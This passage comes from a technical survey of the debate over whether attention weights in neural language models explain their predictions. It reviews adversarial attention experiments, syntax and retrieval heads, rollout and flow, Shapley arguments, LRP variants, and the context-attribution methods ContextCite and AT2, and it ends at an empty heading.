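Bastings and Filippova reach the critics' practical conclusion without relying on any of these experiments. They begin with the purpose of the explanation, which in most papers on attention is to show a developer which input words were most relevant to a prediction. Gradient methods, LRP and deletion are designed to show this. They start from the chosen output and normally take in the whole path from the word embeddings to that output, whereas an attention weight belongs to one step on that path. Bastings and Filippova see no reason to prefer attention once the goal and the user are made explicit.

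They also find it odd that researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could simply use them instead. They cite Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), who found that even in translation, where plots of attention first looked convincing, gradient-based methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

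The argument's main strength is that it shifts the burden of proof. It can succeed even if attention weights are useful, provided that a more direct method is available with little extra effort. Its weakness is that a method designed to explain predictions may still explain them wrongly. Bastings and Filippova admit that some of the alternatives have produced unreliable or unintuitive results, and that deleting words creates inputs unlike the training data, so a drop in the model's score may reflect how unusual the input is. They endorse no particular method. If the post-hoc scores for a given model were no more faithful than its attention weights, their case for switching would not apply to that model.

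The argument also holds only for the goal they specify. They consider it legitimate to study what attention heads do inside a network, and they allow that attention may suit other users. They cite Strout and colleagues (2019), who found that people finished a task faster with attention weights trained under human supervision than with random or unsupervised ones.

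## The case that attention weights can explain, if the claim is narrow

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace in the same year. They argued that trained attention weights can carry information about how words relate to the output, and that researchers have to check this for each model and dataset. They did not claim that a heat map gives the one true reason for a prediction. Others have since narrowed the claim further and treat a head's weights only as a record of where the head took information from.

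### Objections to swapping the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights on each text separately, as if the weights could take any values. The attention module computes the weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts that module together with the rest of the model. To show that other weights are a real alternative, a critic should therefore produce a model that generates them across the whole dataset with one set of parameters.

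The text-by-text search also had a lot of freedom. For an average IMDB review, it could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output number, so Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that people offer attention as *an* explanation, so a second set of weights with the same output does not make the first set false. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of explanation a reader wants. Several plausible explanations can coexist, and testing plausibility means asking people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. For faithful explanations, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for uniqueness has merit, because if a model can produce very different weights for the same predictions, its weights do not reveal how it links input to output. So they kept the search for alternative weights but ran it on whole models.

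### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of BiLSTM with additive attention and six of the two-class datasets. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word model, equal weights | Word-by-word model, own weights | Word-by-word model, BiLSTM's weights | Word-by-word model, adversary's weights |
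|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether each task needs attention by training networks whose attention weights were always equal. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but on AG News it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets. On this view, if shuffling the weights barely changes the predictions on those datasets, that is no evidence against attention as an explanation on others.

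Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much the weights vary by chance, by training eight models from different random starting points. On SST the weights hardly changed. On the diabetes notes, the weights for patients without diabetes differed widely between these models, which makes the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking. A critic could also argue that weights that depend on the random seed are a poor basis for conclusions about the task, even if they describe the model that produced them.

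The third test used a simpler model that processes each word without access to its neighbours, then averages the results using weights supplied from outside. If the BiLSTM's weights mark informative words, they should help this model too, and they did. On the diabetes notes, the model scored 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The order was the same on the other three datasets.

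The last test trained a whole adversarial model $a$ to imitate the predictions of a base model $b$ while attending differently. For each text, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term penalises differences in the predictions. The second rewards differences in attention, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries that matched the base model's F1 even though their attention weights had an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original weights (the maximum is 0.69). Greater divergence often lowered F1. On the diabetes notes, for example, an adversary with a JSD of 0.65 had an F1 of only 0.690. On SST, however, attention could change almost arbitrarily without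 lowering F1.

Training a whole adversarial model also constrained the attention weights more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, which moved them further from the originals while changing the predictions less. For a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search could put all the weight on one arbitrary token, while the adversarial model still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

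Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the adversaries' weights to the word-by-word model. Its F1 fell to 0.503 on the diabetes notes, 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDB. The SST and IMDB scores were well below those achieved with equal weights. The adversary's weights worked as well as the originals only on the anaemia notes. They attributed this to the many positive cases in that dataset and to a few telltale words that an adversary could hardly avoid.

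### What the tests support

The poor scores with adversarial weights show that ordinary training does not pick weights arbitrarily, but they are weaker evidence that the original weights are faithful. A BiLSTM mixes information between words, so an adversary may rely on the hidden state at "was" for good reason, even though its weights would be useless to a model that receives only the word "was". The test therefore measures whether weights point to informative words, not whether the model relied on them. The diabetes result has a further weakness, because its adversary had already lost accuracy. The IMDB and SST results are cleaner because their adversaries had kept nearly all their accuracy.

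Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing. They grant that their own results lend some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, and that anyone seeking a single faithful explanation from attention should be cautious, since adversarial models exist. They tested only LSTMs on binary classification, and their tests involved no human readers.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, checked the hidden states instead of the words. They ranked each text's states by attention weight, pooled the states of equal rank from all texts, and estimated how much information each pool carried about the model's output. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, the higher-ranked pools carried more, even in models trained adversarially. The pattern did not hold where weights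 were nearly equal, and it was less reliable for dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use. This supports reading the darkest parts of a heat map and ignoring small differences in shade. But each pool combines states from the whole dataset, so the result does not show that the heat map of any one prediction is reliable.

### Training hidden states to keep their words

If mixing in the hidden states is what makes attention misleading, designers could train networks to mix less. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried this after first showing why weights are so easy to replace. In these classifiers the last step is linear, with weights $W$ and a constant $b$. Since the attention weights sum to one, the score for a text is

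$$W\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b)$$

Each position thus has its own score, which is what the network would output if that position received all the attention, and the final score is the weighted average of these. If nearly every position favors the same class, no change of weights can alter the result. Tutek and Šnajder found something close to this. On AG News, a single position in the ordinary network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, although most words in a news item indicate little about its topic.

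They blame the training objective, which rewards only the right label and gives the network no reason to keep information about individual words. One remedy, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its word:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to hide 15% of the words during training and have the network predict them from the rest. With tying, positions on AG News gave the correct class an average probability of only 0.615, so the prediction depended more on which positions received weight. The table shows how many points of F1 the networks with additive attention lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights.

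| Dataset | F1 (%), ordinary | F1 (%), tying | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss from shuffling, tying | Loss from shuffling, hidden-word training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

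Tying reduced accuracy only slightly and made the weights much harder to replace. On most datasets, merely attaching each word's embedding to its hidden state had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the final layer could still use the mixed part.

The figures for ordinary networks also limit what the equal-weights test shows. On 20 Newsgroups, Wiegreffe and Pinter's network lost less than one point when it had equal weights from the start of training, while Tutek and Šnajder's lost 9.8 points when they imposed equal weights after training. A network trained with attention can therefore come to depend on it even if the task doesn't require it.

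Weights that are hard to replace meet one of Jain and Wallace's demands, but they may still be unfaithful. Tutek and Šnajder call weights faithful if most of the weight falls on words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Tying also produces a different model, so it does not help someone who has to explain a network already in use. It is also unclear whether tying works as well in deeper networks. In preliminary runs on IMDB with three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary network's score by only 1.4 points, and the drop with tying shrank from 43.3 points to 21.3. Tutek and Šnajder warn that the method is not foolproof and that a single bad explanation can do harm when someone acts on it.

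### Weights as a record of where information moved

A defender can also claim only that a weight measures how much of a token's value vector goes into a head's average, without claiming anything about the output. This is true whatever later layers do with the average. Some heads move information in ways that people can recognise, and for those heads the weights are useful.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 attention heads of the smaller standard version of BERT. They treated the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation and checked the predictions against linguists' annotations. Although BERT had not been trained on grammar, one head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best rule of the type "pick the word two places to the left". Another linked determiners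 such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. But no head was good at syntax in general. The best one found 34.5% of all relations, against 26.3% for a fixed rule. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, likewise found heads that tracked single relations but none that tracked syntax in general, and they doubt that attention weights reveal much of what BERT-style models have learned about syntax.

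Even when a head's weights match a grammatical relation, the network may not use the head for grammar. Large weights can also have little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a text. The head for direct objects, for instance, attends to the separator from most words that are not nouns. Using gradients, they found that changing these weights hardly changes BERT's output, so they suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. Researchers call a token that draws large weights regardless of its meaning an attention sink.

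Showing that a model's output depends on an attention head requires intervening on that head. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed a sentence (the needle) at random points in long unrelated texts and asked language models to repeat it. They scored each head by the share of the needle's tokens that received the head's largest attention weight as the model generated them. Only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and they called these retrieval heads. Switching off the top 50 brought every tested model's score on the needle test below 50, while switching off random heads lowered scores much less. When the needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, a model without its retrieval heads fluently recommended something else.

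Here the weights help explain an output, but only together with the facts that the attended token matches the generated one and that the answer fails without the heads. The method can also miss relevant heads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that the heads doing the retrieval change from one token to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads retrieved at an average step, but 238 did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number from a fixed list of top-scoring heads. An analyst who inspects only a fixed list can therefore miss the heads that copied a particular word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score based on exact copying can also overlook heads that retrieve by meaning, such as when the model paraphrases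 its source.

### Why a head attends where it does

An accurate record of how information moves can still leave out the interesting part of a computation. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), uses attribution graphs to show how a model's internal features lead to one output. A feature here is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a concept people can name. The method holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the actual run, so that the effects of one feature on another simply add up. The graphs therefore show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it.

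For some prompts this omission makes the graph nearly useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the heads attended there. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to option B but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

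Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this step. If the representations behind a head's query and key are each a sum of features, the score before the softmax splits into a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\,(u_i \cdot M w_j)$$

Feature $i$ is active at the query's position with strength $a_i$ and direction $u_i$. Feature $j$ is active at the key's position with strength $b_j$ and direction $w_j$. $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also has terms for constants and for whatever the features don't capture. The largest terms show which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention.

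In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the score calculation of these heads, roughly 3 to 10% of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Because the intervention changed only the scores, not the value vectors, it is direct evidence that the answer depended on where these heads attended. In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side changed which heads attended to "banana" and flipped the answer from yes to no.

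The method explains attention scores but not the final weights, which also depend on the scores of every other token. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also label a head by its role in the prompt they are studying, and do not expect that to be its only role.

Later work at Anthropic supports this caution. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe one head with three unrelated behaviours. It links the two parts of a year such as 1776, the parts of a long word, and one line break to the previous one. They also found a head that, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", put a weight of 0.87 on an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features into the position of "a". The later head appears to link places that do not belong together, and its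 weight fell to 0.08 when they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia". A heat map of this head would correctly show which position it attended to, but would mislead anyone who took the weight to be about the word "a".

### Many patterns for one task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether attention normally mirrors the structure of a task, as the heads for syntax and retrieval might suggest. They used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The correct closing bracket depends on the last unmatched opening bracket, so a person would expect attention to fall there.

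Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate these languages, at any length, with equal attention weights on all the brackets so far. The first layer encodes each bracket's type and nesting depth. In the second, the value vectors make the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel out. After "[()", the round brackets cancel and the square one remains, so the feed-forward network can determine that "]" is the bracket to close with. Under mild conditions, any two-layer model of this kind that predicts perfectly at every length must have such cancellation, because otherwise a long run of matched pairs would outweigh the other brackets. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition.

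Training does not favour the attention pattern a person would expect. Small transformers with two layers and one head all reached at least 97% accuracy in predicting the closing bracket, but most of their attention patterns did not track the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues trained 40 copies from different starting points and summed the squared differences between their tables of attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 with information about position and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random tables. It fell to 0.24 when they restricted the first layer to bracket type and depth. Without that restriction, two copies differed almost as much as random tables would, but the weights within one copy were not necessarily noise. The models also did much worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, so many had probably not learned the general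 rule.

A clear attention pattern can also mislead. One model copied its input with over 90% accuracy while its single attention layer focused on closing brackets. Focusing on brackets doesn't help with copying, which the model could do through the residual connection that bypasses attention.

Wen and colleagues regard equal weights as unfaithful because they reflect nothing of the task, but faithfulness concerns the model, which may solve a task in a way that the task's structure does not suggest. In the equal-weights transformer, the weights correctly show that every bracket entered the average equally. A reader goes wrong only by concluding that every bracket mattered equally to the prediction. The result is therefore strong evidence against inferring importance, or the model's method, from weights alone, but it does not undermine the claim about movement. Wen and colleagues add that readable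 patterns can still arise, and that their result does not contradict research that traces how several components work together.

The importance of the weights also depends on the task. According to *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), transformers whose query and key matrices are frozen at random starting values can still compete at language modelling. Their weights still vary with the input, since the fixed matrices act on different tokens. Experiments with entirely random attention scores indicated that attention is largely responsible for reasoning from the prompt, while the feed-forward layers hold most of the memorised knowledge. Wu and colleagues similarly found that switching off retrieval heads hardly affected answers that a model gave directly from memory, but seriously harmed its performance when it had to reason step by step and refer back to the question.

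## The case for correcting attention weights

Some researchers accept much of the critics' evidence but still want to use attention to explain predictions. They argue that raw weights are misleading because they omit known parts of the computation, and that adding those parts back can provide useful information about which tokens mattered. From 2020 to 2022, they mostly did this with fixed formulas, tested on BERT and models of similar size. Newer methods have largely replaced these formulas for today's language models. Some trace relevance back from the output, and others use experiments to determine which heads are reliable.

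### Multiplying by the size of the value vector

A large share of a very short value vector adds little to a head's average. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore scored each token by the length of the whole term that it adds to the head's output:

$$\lVert \alpha_t f(x_t) \rVert = \alpha_t \lVert f(x_t) \rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's representation as it enters the layer, and $f(x_t)$ is its value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.2, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2. Multiplying weight by length gives scores of 0.14 and 0.6, so the token with the smaller weight contributes over four times as much.

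Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 text samples from Wikipedia. The results changed most for the separator, BERT's main attention sink. Its weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tend to go with short vectors and the two cancel out. This supports what Clark and colleagues suggested, that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to contribute. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also produces shorter vectors for frequent words, while its attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency.

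In a transformer that translates German into English, the corrected scores matched words to their translations better than the attention weights did. The corrected scores describe what a head collects more accurately, but they do little to explain the prediction. They measure a vector's length but not its direction, so two long vectors may cancel each other out, or later layers may not use them. Each score also covers only one layer.

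### Tracing weights back to the input

In upper layers, each position already contains information from many words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the words themselves. Both start by allowing for the residual connection. They average the table of attention weights $W$ (usually itself a mean over heads) with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a position that keeps only its own content:

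$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout then multiplies these tables from the last layer to the first. For example, a two-layer classifier might receive the input "not good" and base its prediction on a special token.

| Layer and position being updated | Raw weights on "not", "good", special token | After allowing for the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
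| Layer 1, "good" | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, special token | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
| Layer 2, special token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

Information from "not" can reach the verdict through any of the three positions in layer 1. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.38$$

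The same sum for "good" is 0.235. The raw weights in layer 2 are 0.6 for "good" and 0.2 for "not", but rollout reverses the order because, in layer 1, the position of "good" attended heavily to "not" and the special token also attended to "not".

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between the verdict and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "not" gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7 and "good" gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The scores need not sum to one because each word's score is calculated separately.

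Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with gradients and with blank-out, a variant of leave-one-out that replaces a word with a placeholder. The table shows average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

| Score | Blank-out, scores from layer 1 | Blank-out, scores from layer 6 | Gradient, scores from layer 6 |
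|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both corrections help a lot. But the raw weights of the first layer, where little mixing has occurred, agree with blank-out almost as well as rollout through all six layers does. The gain also nearly vanished on another task, sentiment classification with a small BERT-style model, where the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

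Both methods omit the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and they assume that the residual connection carries half of the information in every layer. Like raw weights, they give the same scores whichever output the analyst wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about rollout. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models that generate text, where no token can attend to later ones, both methods would favour early tokens unless the analyst corrects for this.

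Rollout has not worked well on such models. *AtMan* (2023) proposed a perturbation method that reduces the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. This method reached a mean average precision of 73.7 at locating the answer to a question in a passage, compared with 23.1 for an adapted version of rollout. Attention flow required too much computation to run on large language models. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16.

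Researchers still use rollout, especially for image transformers, and *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to weight each head. Some also make more modest claims for rollout, as in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which treats the result as a description of how attention could spread influence rather than the exact history of the hidden states.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

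Attention flow seemed to have a theoretical advantage over rollout. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) set out to prove that attention flows are Shapley values, the scores on which SHAP is based, and that raw attention weights are not.

Their argument against raw weights is that the weights cannot be Shapley values. Shapley values add up to the total payoff, so if the weights were Shapley values, the payoff would have to be the total attention. Every token that attends to others gives out weights that sum to one, so it adds exactly 1 to that total whichever tokens are already present. Its Shapley value would then be 1, and no such token could receive more attention than another. The same argument rules out rollout. Leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values either, except in degenerate cases, because they only measure what a token adds when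 all the others are present.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument about attention flow requires that all the tokens being compared come from the same layer and that the payoff is the total flow. They argue that blocking one token then removes only that token's flow. Each token would add the same amount to the total regardless of the order in which tokens are added, and this amount would be its Shapley value.

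In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) found a mistake in this step. Tokens in one layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same position, but only 0.5 can leave it. Whichever token is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. Yet an algorithm that maximises the total flow may assign all 0.5 to one of them. Metzger and colleagues repaired the result by computing a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows. The repaired result is trivial, as they acknowledge, because any scores are Shapley values if the payoff is defined as their sum.

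The result would do little to explain the model's predictions even if the original proof had been valid. SHAP divides up the model's output, whereas these values divide up an amount of attention. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct.

### Bringing in the output

To make attention scores refer to a particular output, an analyst can multiply each weight by the derivative of that output's score with respect to the weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, describe a version called Grad-SAM, which Barkan and colleagues introduced in 2021. For an output score $f$ and a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, it computes

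$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell h} \circ \max\!\left(0, \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{\ell h}}\right)$$

where $A^{\ell h}$ is the table of weights for one head and $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The derivative also brings in the value vector. If $\tilde{v}$ is the head's weighted average, then

$$\alpha_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_t} = (\alpha_t v_t) \cdot \nabla_{\tilde{v}} f$$

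The right-hand side estimates how much the token's contribution to the average pushes the output up or down. It therefore depends on the vector's direction, unlike the length used by Kobayashi and colleagues. But Grad-SAM sets negative derivatives to zero, so it cannot show evidence against the prediction. It also averages over layers without tracing the mixing between them. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined gradient weighting with rollout to account for this mixing, and *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) restricted their scheme to the heads it identified as important.

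Eggen and colleagues also used the table $M$ as the payoff in a Shapley calculation. In their simplest version, the payoff of a set of tokens is the sum of the tokens' scores, so the calculation returns those scores unchanged.

LRP goes further and covers every component of the network. Its basic rule suits linear layers, but attention multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the weights as constants, so each head becomes a linear layer and all the relevance passes through the value vectors. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), instead splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can also get credit for influencing where a head attended.

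*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the relevances assigned by the half-and-half rule depend on the order of multiplication. Take $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24. If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the rule assigns the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the rule assigns them 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to each input in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

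In BERT models that classify film reviews, You et al. found that treating the attention weights as constants agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of their scores, so the choice between the two rules depends partly on which test is used.

AttnLRP is still in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts its rules for models that process both images and text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines LRP rules for elementary operations, so engineers do not have to write a new rule for each new type of network component. These methods differ greatly from reading a heat map of attention weights, because the weights are only one part of the score's calculation.

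### Deleting sentences and fitting a simple model

Language models often answer questions from documents supplied with the question, and a user may want to know which sentences led to a given statement. Researchers call this context attribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, addressed it without using attention. Their method is close to LIME, with whole sentences in place of words:

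1. Delete a random half or so of the sentences in the context, and compute how probable the model's original statement now is.
2. Repeat this for a number of random deletions, such as 32.
3. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the statement's probability from which sentences were present.

If $v_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, and $p(v)$ is the resulting probability of the statement, the surrogate is

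$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of sentence $i$. The left-hand side converts a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into an unbounded number, which suits a linear model better. The fitting procedure pushes most coefficients to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of deletions low. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

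ContextCite is designed to find the sentences that caused a model to generate a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, that sentence should still get a high score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls when they delete the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

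$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(\text{all sources}) - \log p(\text{top } k \text{ deleted})$$

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop in log-probability is about 2.3. A larger drop means the method found sources that matter more. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. It is the rank correlation, over many random deletions, between the actual probabilities and predictions made by adding up the scores of the remaining sources.

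With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on three datasets and two models. One alternative, average attention, averages a source's weights over all heads and layers. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Someone who tested it only on Llama-3-8B could easily have concluded that it was reliable.

ContextCite remains a common point of comparison. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested it and three other methods on a different problem, distinguishing statements that come from the context from those the model could have made from memory. ContextCite's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because every new response requires its own deletions and its own surrogate model.

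### AT2: one coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict the results of such deletions from attention weights. Their method is called AT2, short for Attribution with Attention. It assumes that some heads are good guides to what the model uses and others are not, which would explain why a plain average is unreliable. The score of a source $s$ is

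$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of the source, averaged over the tokens of the generated statement. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much that head counts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 has 1,024 coefficients for it, which stay the same for every text.

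Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B a weight of 0.1, while another head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plain average favours B, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the first head has a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.61 for A and 0.18 for B.

AT2 learns the coefficients from deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random deletions for each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. They deleted each source with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to its tokens. All coefficients started out equal, which is the same as average attention. Training then adjusted them to raise the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of the deletions. AT2 explains a new response without any deletions, by multiplying the response's attention weights by the coefficients and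 adding up the results.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football match and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The head with the highest coefficient attended to passages clearly relevant to the answer, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to unrelated parts of the report. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

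Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on context attribution and thought attribution, with 400 examples from each dataset. For context attribution, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on one set of news summaries and three sets of questions. For thought attribution, the task of identifying which parts of a model's written reasoning led to its final response, they used a version of Qwen-7B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS, with both single tokens and whole sentences as sources.

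AT2 consistently did better than average attention and a gradient method that sums the gradient's absolute values. It did about as well as a surrogate fitted separately to each response using many deletions, as in ContextCite. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked for sentences.

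Once trained, AT2 takes very little compute. Efficient software often does not store attention weights, but even when AT2 had to recompute them, it took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. Fitting a separate surrogate for each response takes at least 32 forward passes to reach similar quality, so AT2 makes up for its 64,000 training passes after about 2,000 responses.

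Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages among several irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages with the highest scores and had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by a separate surrogate based on 32 deletions.

### Does AT2 vindicate attention?

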